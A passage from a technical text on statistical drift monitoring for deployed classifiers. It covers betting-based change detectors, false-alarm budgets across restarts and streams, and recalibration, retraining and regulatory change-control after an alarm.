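An operator who wants a lifetime cap can still start a new game at every case, as long as all the games share a single dollar. The weights w(1), w(2), … say how much of it goes to each start time, and they add up to 1. Farran's calibration monitor, PITMonitor, uses w(t) = 1/(t(t + 1)), so the first game gets 1/2, the second 1/6 and the third 1/12. If e(t) is the multiplier for case t, the total capital in the games that have started is

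M(t) = e(t)(M(t − 1) + w(t)), with M(0) = 0.

This is the Shiryaev–Roberts recursion with w(t) in place of the sponsor's new dollar. After t cases, 1/(t + 1) of the original dollar is still in reserve for later games. The sum of this reserve and the capital in play, M(t), is a test supermartingale that starts at 1. Ville's inequality applies to the sum, and M(t) is always slightly smaller, so an alarm at 20 still has a lifetime false-alarm probability of at most 5%.

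Late games start with very little money. The game that starts at case t has to multiply its stake by 20t(t + 1) to reach 20 on its own, which is a factor of about 2 billion after 10,000 normal cases. But the capital grows exponentially after a shift, so the extra delay depends only on the logarithm of this factor.

Liu and colleagues use weights that shrink more slowly, roughly as 1/(t(ln t)²), which leaves more capital for late games. The next table compares the rules for the classifier when its error rate jumps to 25%. At that rate, the logarithm of the capital grows by g = 0.07 per case under the best fixed bet against the 11.5% alarm line. The first three columns cap the lifetime chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the last has an average run length of at least a million. The delays are approximate because they ignore chance variation and count only the game that starts with the first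 shifted case (or the single game in the first column).

| Normal cases before the shift | One game from the start | Farran's weights | Liu and colleagues' weights | Shiryaev–Roberts, C = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 210 | 170 | 160 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 17,000 | 310 | 240 | 200 |
| 1 million | 1.7 million | 440 | 320 | 200 |

The weights reduce an impractically long delay to a moderate one, but they don't help if the betting strategy was learned from data that no longer applies. In PITMonitor, the bets from every start time share the same multiplier e(t), which comes from a histogram of all past p-values. After a long quiet period, the histogram mostly reflects normal data and adapts slowly. Farran suggests using fewer bins or resetting the histogram periodically. Liu and colleagues instead give each start time a new betting strategy that uses no earlier cases.

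### Why a lifetime cap must cost some delay

Liu and colleagues (October 2026) prove that if a monitor's chance of ever raising a false alarm is capped, its detection delay must grow with the logarithm of the time of the shift, even when the distributions before and after the shift are known in advance. This is because the cap has to cover an unlimited period of monitoring.

If the second million cases of a stream are divided into 10,000 windows of 100 cases, a total false-alarm chance of 5% has to cover all of them, so at least one window has a false-alarm chance of no more than 5 in a million. If a shift begins just before that window, raising the alarm reliably within 100 cases requires data about 200,000 times as likely after a shift as before one, so the logarithm of the capital has to rise by about 12. At 0.07 per case, it rises by only about 7 in 100 cases. A stream twice as long would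 have twice as many windows, which would increase the required rise by ln 2.

Their own detector comes close to this limit. Its delay grows as ln t₀, plus a much smaller term, where t₀ is the number of normal cases before the shift. In simulations with a sharp or gradual shift, the median delay rose by only 2 to 4 cases each time t₀ grew by a factor of e (about 2.7).

They also tested the new detector on ImageNet-C, the corrupted photographs from the section on reference samples. The score was the entropy of a classifier's predictions, the reference sample had 1,000 clean images, and 8,000 more clean images came before the corrupted ones. The new detector needed a median of 51 corrupted images, while the original conditional martingale needed 245. Within 100 images, the new detector had detected 82% of the shifts, while the conditional and standard martingales had detected none. Both older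 methods were faster only when the shift came after 125 clean images, because a built-in waiting period had kept their betting wealth from falling early on.

Part of the 245 comes from hand-set rules about when to bet, so better settings might narrow the gap. The new detector has no such settings, but its memory use grows with the square of the number of cases, and its computing time grows slightly faster than that. This is manageable for 12,000 cases, the longest run for which Liu and colleagues report timings. For a stream of millions, an operator would probably have to group the cases or use Farran's recursion, which updates the evidence with a fixed amount of work per case.

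An operator who knows roughly how long the model will run can avoid the logarithmic growth in delay. The n/C bound from earlier in this section limits the chance of a false alarm over a run of n cases. A Shiryaev–Roberts monitor with C = 20 million has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in its first million cases. With g = 0.07, its delay is about 240 cases, whether the shift comes early or late.

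### Choosing the run length from costs

If false alarms and delays both have a price, the operator can calculate a sensible run length. The evidence has to grow from about 1 to C, and its logarithm grows by g per case after a shift, so the delay is about ln(C)/g. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, v the chance per case that a harmful shift begins, and h the extra harm per case until someone notices. The expected cost per case is then approximately

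F/C + v h ln(C)/g.

Raising C makes the first term smaller and the second larger. Setting the derivative to zero gives

C = F g/(v h).

Suppose investigating a false alarm is as bad as 200 wrong answers, so F = 200. Harmful shifts begin once in 100,000 cases, so v = 0.00001. The error rate rises from 5% to 25%, so h = 0.2 extra errors per case. With g = 0.07, the optimal C is 7 million and the delay is about 225 cases. The next table shows the loss from setting C ten times too high or too low, in wrong answers per 100,000 cases.

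| C | False alarms | Delay in cases | Harm during the delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700,000 | 29 | 192 | 38 | 67 |
| 7 million | 3 | 225 | 45 | 48 |
| 70 million | 0.3 | 258 | 52 | 52 |

Setting C ten times too low raises the total cost by 40%, but ten times too high raises it by only 8%, so an operator who is unsure should choose a high level. At the optimum there are C × v = 70 real shifts for every false alarm. This ratio equals F g/h, so it doesn't depend on how often shifts happen, which is what an operator is least likely to know.

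These estimates are approximate because they treat C as the actual run length, although the true one is often longer, and assume that the operator restarts the monitor after each alarm. The largest uncertainty is g, which depends on the size of the shift. If the error rate rises to 15% instead of 25%, g falls to about 0.006 and the delay at C = 7 million grows to about 2,800 cases. A tighter bound on the launch error rate can also reduce the delay more than a better choice of C. With the looser Hoeffding bound, g would be 0.04 and the delay for the original shift almost 400 cases, and no sensible change to C could make up the difference.

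### Running many monitors at once

An organisation may run a separate monitor for each customer group, hospital or model. If it runs 100 monitors, and each would average a million cases before a false alarm, the first false alarm could come after an average of 10,000 cases per stream.

Whether this calls for higher alarm levels depends on the consequences of a false alarm. If each group has its own shifts and an alarm leads to checks in that group alone, the calculation above holds for every group separately. Monitoring 100 groups then multiplies both false and real alarms by 100. The operator needs higher levels if any alarm halts the whole system, or if all 100 monitors apply different scores to the same stream. Multiplying C by 100 restores the original run length and adds ln(100)/g, or about 66 cases, to the delay.

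Some operators care most about the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, show that a finite run length can't guarantee a low rate. If nothing ever changes, a false alarm still comes eventually, whether the run length is 10,000 or 10 million, and someone who stops to report at that moment reports only false alarms.

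They propose limiting the false discovery rate relative to the expected monitoring time instead. With a limit of α per case and an average of B cases monitored, the rate is at most αB. One of their procedures keeps an e-detector for each of K streams and ranks the values from highest to lowest. It finds the largest r for which the r-th value is at least K/(αr), then raises the alarm for the top r streams. With 100 streams and α = 1/8,000, a single alarm needs a value of at least 800,000, but ten simultaneous alarms need only 80,000 each. The streams may depend on each other, provided that each bet stays fair given the past data from all of them.

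In a simulation, Dandapanthula and Ramdas monitored 100 streams for 400 cases. The mean rose by half a standard deviation at case 101 in either 10 or 50 of the streams. The delay is the average number of shifted cases until the method flagged 80% of the changed streams.

| Alarm level | False alarm anywhere if nothing changes | Delay, 10 streams changed | Delay, 50 streams changed |
|---|---|---|---|
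| 8,000 for each stream, no correction | 97% | 61 | 68 |
| 800,000 for each stream | 3.1% | 104 | 112 |
| 800,000/r, by rank | 3.1% | 85 | 77 |

The ranking rule removes much of the delay, especially when many streams change together. But it limits only the share of alarms that are false, whereas the fixed level of 800,000 limits the expected number of false alarms. A stricter alternative keeps the false discovery rate below a fixed limit however long monitoring lasts. The survey *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) points out that the alarm level then has to rise over time, so late changes can take very long to detect, much as they do under a lifetime cap.

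An operator who only needs to know that something has changed, for example because all the models share one data supplier, can find out faster by pooling the evidence. In Dandapanthula and Ramdas's comparison on 50 streams, methods that combined the streams into one alarm usually raised it sooner than methods that had to identify which streams had changed, particularly when half of the streams had changed.

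## After the alarm: recalibrate, retrain or stop

An alarm is evidence of a change, but the operator still has to find the cause and choose a remedy. The response has six steps:

1. Limit the harm at once by deferring more cases or stopping the classifier.
2. Estimate when the change began.
3. Diagnose what changed.
4. Repair the threshold, the probabilities or the model itself.
5. Validate the repair on labels that played no part in it.
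6. Restart the monitor.

### Limiting the harm

Suppose a wrong answer from the classifier costs $100, a human review costs $6, and reviewers make no mistakes. If the error rate has risen to 25%, each case the classifier decides alone costs $25 on average, so sending it to a reviewer saves $19. If the alarm is false and the rate is still 5%, the classifier costs $5 per case, and a review costs $1 more. Stopping the classifier is cheaper on average whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 1 in 20. If an error costs only $20, as in an earlier example, the classifier costs $5 per case even after the shift. That is less than a review, so the operator should leave it running during the repair.

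Reviewers may not have time for all 1,000 cases. If they can handle 600, the operator can raise the confidence threshold until the classifier keeps only its 400 most confident cases. This helps only if the classifier still makes fewer errors when it is more confident, which the operator can check by auditing a small sample of those cases.

The classifier should keep running on the cases that go to reviewers, but its answers should not trigger any action. Each review then supplies a label for repairing the classifier.

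### Estimating when the change began

The starting date helps the operator find the cause, such as a software update or a new group of customers. It also shows which past decisions may need correcting. With the 5% audit described earlier, about 1,060 cases pass between the change and the alarm, and roughly 265 of the answers are wrong.

CUSUM takes the case at which the capital was lowest as the last normal one. In the previous section's example, the capital was lowest after 40 right answers, so the estimated change begins at case 41. The first case after the estimated change is always an error, because right answers only lower the capital. The true change may have come a few cases earlier.

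Farran estimates the change point from conformal p-values. For each case where the change could have started, PITMonitor sorts the later p-values into bins and computes a Bayes factor. This is the probability of the bin counts if the bins' probabilities are unknown, divided by the probability of the same counts if all bins are equally likely. The estimated change point is the start with the largest Bayes factor. Suppose there are only two bins, and 9 of the last 10 p-values are above 0.5. With Farran's prior for the unknown probabilities, the Bayes factor is about 9.5. If 14 of the last 20 p-values are above 0.5, the Bayes factor for the earlier start is only 0.9, so the later start explains the data better. The method assumes a single change, so its estimate is harder to interpret when a shift spreads in stages.

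If the window starts too early, the data used for the repair will include cases from before the shift. For example, if 20 of 100 labelled cases come from before the shift, with a 5% error rate, and 80 come from after it, with a 25% error rate, the average error rate is 21%. Starting the window a little later than the estimated time of the shift discards a few labels but reduces this risk.

The cases that raised the alarm usually contain more errors than the next ones will, because alarms tend to come during unlucky runs. They can still be useful for retraining, but the operator should set and test a new threshold on cases that arrived after the alarm.

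Vovk and colleagues suggest, but did not test, another way to choose retraining data. The operator trains a scoring model on recent data, then runs a conformal martingale backwards in time until it detects a loss of exchangeability. With an alarm level of 100, the chance that the run stops while the data are still exchangeable is at most 1%. But the backward run also has a detection delay. If it raises the alarm after 70 cases from before the change, the retraining data include those cases, and the operator has to estimate the change point within the backward run to remove them.

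Researchers have built a similar step into a drift detector for clinical prediction models. With each alarm, the detector proposes a window of recent data. In the researchers' simulations, these windows contained mostly data from after the drift began.

### How WATCH separates two kinds of shift

*WATCH* runs two conformal martingales side by side. The main monitor scores the model's error, so it needs labels. The input monitor scores each case only by the distance from its input to the nearest training input.

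When the input monitor reaches a chosen level, WATCH starts to reweight the old cases with which the main monitor compares new ones. The weight of a case with input x is

w(x) = (probability of x now) / (probability of x before).

WATCH estimates this ratio with a classifier that learns to tell old inputs from new ones.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening condition, and 20 of the 100 patients in its calibration sample are young. If 60% of new patients are young, each young patient in the sample gets a weight of 3 and each older one a weight of 0.5. Suppose the model's error on a new patient is larger than its errors on all the young patients and half of the older ones. The other 40 calibration errors are larger still, but they count as only 20 after weighting. If only the age mix has changed, the weighted p-values stay uniform, so the main monitor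 should not raise an alarm.

WATCH also uses the weights to adjust the model's prediction intervals, which become narrower when easy cases become more common. Reweighting can't help if the hospital starts to admit very old patients who were absent from the old data, or if a new microbe makes sepsis more common among children. The two monitors together suggest which kind of shift has occurred:

| Input monitor | Main monitor | Likely cause | Response |
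|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | A mild covariate shift | Keep the model and the new weights |
| Alarm | Alarm | A covariate shift too large for the old data to represent | Collect labels for the new inputs and retrain |
| No alarm | Alarm | A concept shift | Retrain on recent answers |

The second row is ambiguous because a concept shift that comes with a change in the inputs can produce the same two alarms. The third row depends on the input monitor having had enough time and a suitable score to detect a covariate shift.

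In one test of *WATCH*, a model predicted medical spending for 3,000 people, using intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. The mix of people changed after the first 500, but the change was harmless, and coverage with the old intervals rose. On average over 200 runs, a standard conformal martingale still raised an alarm, while WATCH narrowed its intervals, kept coverage on target and raised no alarm.

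Another test changed the brightness of photographs. WATCH raised no alarm at the lowest severity, where more than half of the photographs were clean, or at the middle severity, where 40% were. It raised an alarm at the highest severity, where 30% were clean. The standard martingale raised an alarm even at the lowest severity. These results are averages over only five runs.

For concept shifts, the researchers compared WATCH with the risk monitor of Podkopaev and Ramdas, using a tolerance of zero. With a lifetime false-alarm limit of 1%, WATCH took an average of 116, 190 and 173 cases to detect the shift on three datasets, against 537, 603 and 803 for the risk monitor. The reweighting does not explain this advantage, because standard conformal martingales were just as fast. Most of the gap disappeared when both methods instead had an average run length of 20,000, with delays of 102, 156 and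 143 cases for WATCH and 111, 154 and 193 for the risk monitor.

The limit on false alarms assumes the estimated weights are exactly right, so an alarm can also mean the estimate is poor. WATCH also stops adding cases to its calibration sample once it begins to adapt. P-values from a fixed sample are dependent (see the section on reference samples), so the stated limit may not hold exactly in this phase.

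WATCH also doesn't replace a risk monitor, because it can keep coverage on target by widening its intervals while the model's errors grow.

### When a new threshold is enough

A new threshold can restore safety if confidence still separates easy cases from hard ones. Suppose the threshold is 0.90 and the error rate on accepted cases has risen to 25%. The table compares two classifiers with the same overall error rate that differ in how their errors relate to confidence.

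| Threshold | Share of accepted cases kept | Error rate if confidence still ranks cases well | Error rate if errors no longer depend on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 10% | 25% |
| 0.99 | 20% | 4% | 25% |

In the third column, a threshold of 0.99 brings the error rate well below the 10% limit. The classifier then decides only 140 cases a day on its own instead of 700, but it can stay in use while the developers work on a better model. In the last column, no threshold helps, so the operator has to stop the classifier or retrain it.

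According to *Learning from drops*, a review of AI methods for liquid biopsies in cancer, modest updates may be enough when a model still ranks patients well but its predicted risks are systematically wrong. The smallest update changes only the model's intercept, which raises or lowers every predicted risk. The next also changes the slope, which spreads the risks out or draws them together. If the relation between the predictors and the outcome has changed substantially, developers may have to re-estimate some or all of the predictors' effects. Each further step requires more data because it involves more parameters.

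Among children with Kawasaki disease, coronary aneurysms occurred in 2.4% of patients in one Chinese city and 9.7% in another. This difference left a model for predicting the aneurysms miscalibrated, and *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* corrected it by changing only the intercept. Under a pure label shift of this size, the odds for every patient rise by the same factor of about 4.4, so the ranking of patients stays the same and a predicted risk of 10% becomes 33%.

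### How many fresh labels a recalibration needs

The arithmetic is simplest for a model that predicts a number with a range around it that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The score is the absolute error, and the threshold is the half-width of the range. With n fresh labels, the next score is equally likely to take any of n + 1 ranks. If the threshold is the kth smallest of the n scores, the next score is at or below it with probability k/(n + 1). For 95% coverage, k must be at least 0.95(n + 1).

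With 18 labels, even the largest score is too low, because the next score exceeds it with probability 1/19, or 5.3%. With 19 labels, that probability is exactly 5%, so 19 is the minimum.

This 95% is an average over all the calibration samples the operator could have drawn. For continuous scores, the coverage that a particular sample achieves follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, which gives these figures:

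| Fresh labels | Threshold | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance that coverage is below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | largest score | 4.8 points | 13.5% |
| 100 | 96th smallest score | 2.1 points | 2.4% |
| 500 | 476th smallest score | 1.0 point | below 0.01% |

An operator who audits 35 cases a day collects 19 labels within a day and 100 in three days. It may be sensible to set a cautious temporary threshold first and replace it once 100 labels are available.

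Choosing the classifier's deferral threshold requires a test of the error rate among accepted cases, like the one in the first section. Suppose the operator tests two candidates, 0.95 and 0.99, against the 10% limit and allows a 5% total chance of approving a bad one, or 2.5% for each. If the operator checks 100 fresh cases above 0.99, that threshold passes with 4 errors but fails with 5, because a true error rate of 10% would produce 4 or fewer errors 2.4% of the time and 5 or fewer more than 2.5% of the time.

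### Two schedules for retraining

Vovk and colleagues propose two schedules that combine conformal martingales with a planned lifespan for the model. Both start in the same way:

1. Choose a target lifespan C, for example a million cases.
2. Split the training data into three folds and start a martingale on each, with a model trained on the other two, as in the wine experiments.
3. Continue all three martingales on the incoming cases, and retrain early if two of them reach 100.

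Users still receive predictions from a model trained on all the data. The three smaller models serve only for monitoring, so the alarm is indirect evidence about the deployed model.

The schedules differ in what happens later, when the martingales have lost most of their capital:

| | Variable schedule | Fixed schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Planned retraining date | None | After C cases |
| Later alarm | Two of three Shiryaev–Roberts statistics reach C | Two of three CUSUM statistics reach a level found by simulation |
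| Level for C = 1 million | 1 million | 400,000 |
| False alarms | One comes eventually | At most a 3% chance before the planned date |

The two-of-three vote keeps one unlucky split of the data from triggering a retraining. It also halves the bound on the probability of a false alarm, from 3% if any one martingale could trigger retraining to 1.5%. If the data are exchangeable, each martingale has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, so the expected number that do is at most 0.03. A false alarm requires at least two, so its probability is at most half of 0.03, or 1.5%. This holds however strongly the three martingales depend on each other.

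The same argument applies to the CUSUM vote. A single CUSUM statistic reached 400,000 in 820 of 100,000 simulated streams (0.82%), each a million cases long, and a 99.9% confidence interval for the true probability lies below 1%. The vote therefore has at most a 1.5% chance of a false alarm, and the bounds for the two parts of the fixed schedule add up to 3%.

The variable schedule makes the time of the next retraining hard to predict. In the previous section, a single Shiryaev–Roberts statistic set for a life of a million cases gave false-alarm times with a mean of 1.125 million cases but a median of only 0.78 million. Vovk and colleagues don't report these figures for the vote, but they note that variation in retraining times may be a problem if retraining is complicated and needs advance planning. The fixed schedule is better for operators who have to plan ahead, and the variable one suits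 those who can retrain easily at any time.

Since both schedules test exchangeability, an operator can start the diagnosis when the alarm sounds and retrain only if a risk monitor or an audit confirms harm.

### Letting the bets update the model

Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, use the bets to change the model without waiting for an alarm or for labels. Their method, POEM, tracks the classifier's uncertainty, again measured by the entropy of its predicted probabilities. It works as follows for each new image:

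1. Find the share u of old images with an entropy at or below that of the new one. If nothing has changed, u is roughly uniform.
2. Multiply the capital by 1 + ε(u − 0.5), where past images determine ε, the direction and size of the bet.
3. Calculate a target share, ½εu² + (1 − ½ε)u.
4. Find the old entropy that corresponds to the target share, and adjust the classifier slightly to bring its entropy on the new image closer to it.
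5. Update ε for the next image.

If the classifier has been unusually uncertain about recent images, ε is positive. With ε = 1 and u = 0.90, the target share is 0.855, so the update makes the classifier slightly more confident. If ε is 0, the target equals the current value and the classifier does not change. A lasting shift therefore causes larger updates than normal data, which cause almost none. The updates change only the normalization layers, which rescale signals inside the network.

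Bar and colleagues tested POEM on ImageNet-C photographs with 15 kinds of corruption at the highest severity. The table gives the average accuracy for two types of network.

| Method | Vision transformer | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 51.65% | 31.44% |
| TENT, which always pushes the entropy down | 62.21% | 25.46% |
| EATA, the best of four competing methods | 64.14% | 38.63% |
| POEM | 67.36% | 38.90% |

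POEM clearly outperformed EATA with the vision transformer, but the two were nearly equal with ResNet50. ResNet50 did worse with TENT than with no adaptation, which shows the danger of rewarding confidence without a check. On normal photographs, POEM kept about the same accuracy as the original model and hardly changed its parameters. It also adapted quickly, improving accuracy in a stream that switched to a new corruption every 100 images.

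The method assumes that the relation between images and labels stays the same. If it changes, the classifier can't learn the new relation by matching the old entropies. Bar and colleagues also warn that a label shift may cause needless updates, because a new mix of easy and hard classes also changes the entropies.

POEM's capital also grows more slowly once the model has adapted, because the model's entropies look normal again. Its answers can still be wrong, so an operator who uses POEM needs audits, or the label-free monitor for adapting models described earlier if the monitor's assumption is plausible.

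### Adjusting the threshold after every case

Adaptive conformal methods also adjust continuously, but they use labels and change only the threshold. Suppose all scores lie between 0 and 1, and a miss is a score above the current threshold q. A simple rule for a 5% miss rate is

new q = old q + γ(miss − 0.05),

where miss is 1 or 0. With a step size of γ = 0.05, each miss raises the threshold by 0.0475, and each other case lowers it by 0.0025.

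This works because q can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1. If q goes above 1, there are no misses and it falls; if it goes below 0, every case is a miss and it rises. Over T cases, q changes by γ times the difference between the number of misses and 0.05T, so the average miss rate differs from 5% by at most about 1/(γT). This bound is 2 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 0.2 after 10,000. It holds for any sequence of cases, exchangeable or not.

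The guarantee covers only the average, so a long run of misses followed by a long run of needlessly wide ranges can satisfy it. The rule can also hide the model's failure by keeping the miss rate at 5% with ranges too wide to be useful. The rule needs a label for every case, and if labels arrive 30 days late, the corrections are also 30 days late.

Recalibrating only after an alarm keeps the threshold fixed in normal times, which makes decisions consistent and gives the operator a clear moment to look for a cause. The drawback is the harm done before the alarm. Continuous adjustment suits forecasts whose outcomes arrive quickly, such as hourly electricity demand. Recalibrating after an alarm is more practical for a classifier that rarely gets labels. An operator who adjusts continuously can still monitor the width of the ranges, or the share of deferred cases, to see when the model itself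 needs improvement.

### Validating the repair and restarting the monitor

Proving that a repair works takes more labels than detecting the failure did. If the repaired classifier has an error rate of 5%, a gambler who bets that the rate is below 10% needs about 180 labelled cases to reach a capital of 20. Detecting an error rate of 25% against the same limit takes about 32, because 25% is much further from 10% than 5% is. When reviewers handle all the classifier's usual 700 cases a day, the 180 labels arrive within hours. At 35 audits a day, they take about five days.

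The new monitor should keep the original limit. Suppose a repaired model has an error rate of 9%. If the operator treats this as the new launch rate and adds the 5-point tolerance again, the limit rises from 10% to 14%, and each later mediocre repair could raise it further.

Every restart also brings a new chance of a false alarm. If each monitor has a 5% lifetime limit on that chance, ten monitors can have up to a 50% chance of at least one false alarm. To keep the total at 5%, the operator can give the kth monitor 1/(k(k + 1)) of that 5%, the same weights that Farran uses for possible starting times. The table shows the result for a fixed limit of 10% and a rise in the error rate to 25%.

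| Monitor | False-alarm budget | Alarm level | Approximate delay in labelled cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 40 | 40 |
| 2nd | 0.83% | 120 | 52 |
| 3rd | 0.42% | 240 | 59 |
| 10th | 0.045% | 2,200 | 83 |

The delays rise much more slowly than the alarm levels. If the operator plans for at most ten monitors, equal shares of 0.5% give each one an alarm level of 200 and a delay of about 57 cases. For a monitor with an estimated launch rate, the operator has to divide its share again between the validation sample and the stream. If the operator also wants to limit the chance of ever approving a bad repair, the validation tests need a separate budget, divided in the same way.

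An operator who controls the average run length doesn't need to divide a false-alarm probability among restarts. The same level C applies after each one, and in the long run at most one case in C triggers a false alarm. This is simpler for a model that developers expect to retrain many times.

### Preapproved changes to medical AI

Makers of medical devices may need a regulator's permission before they can change a model. In the United States, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how a manufacturer can get changes approved in advance. The plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. FDA's 2025 version has the same three parts. It is a set of recommendations, but some of the requirements it describes are law.

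If a change is in the authorized plan and the manufacturer follows the protocol, the manufacturer doesn't need to make a new submission. A significant change that is outside the plan or departs from the protocol probably requires a new submission. FDA recommends that the plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate. The plan should also state whether software makes the changes automatically or people make them, and setting boundaries for automatic updates may help.

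A manufacturer therefore has to design much of the response before the first alarm. For the classifier, a plan could allow thresholds between 0.90 and 0.99, require at least 100 fresh labels for each new threshold, and specify the test that the threshold must pass. Such a plan would not cover a retrained model.

These rules are still developing. In August, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalized principles for similar plans in other countries.

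### Evidence from hospitals

Hospitals provide some of the best evidence that models drift and that updating them helps. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes models that predicted whether COVID-19 patients in New York City would survive for 28 days after admission. Treatments and the mix of patients changed quickly during the first wave, and the models' calibration got worse. The researchers measured calibration over windows of 2,000 patients, moving forward 500 at a time, and updated the models whenever miscalibration exceeded a threshold. For all three types of model they tried, the updated versions stayed well calibrated through later waves and always performed better than the originals.

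That study supports updating in response to measured miscalibration, but its trigger was not an anytime-valid test. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that frequent recalibration worked better than other strategies and that its performance depended least on the update interval and the length of the data window. If labels are plentiful and recalibration takes little effort, a regular schedule may work well without any alarm. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* argues for feeding monitoring results directly into updates, so that less time passes between drift and repair.

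Updates that help on average may not help every group. *Emerging algorithmic bias* followed models of surgical risk from 2014 to 2023 and updated them based on their performance across all patients, as is current practice. Updates triggered by overall performance can miss a decline in a small group, so the operator should validate each update separately for every group that matters.

No published deployment appears to show that sequential alarms improved outcomes for patients or other users. The clinical studies measure prediction quality, and the experiments with betting methods use simulations or recorded data. To show a benefit, researchers would have to compare alarm-triggered updates with regularly scheduled ones in similar hospitals and measure patient outcomes.
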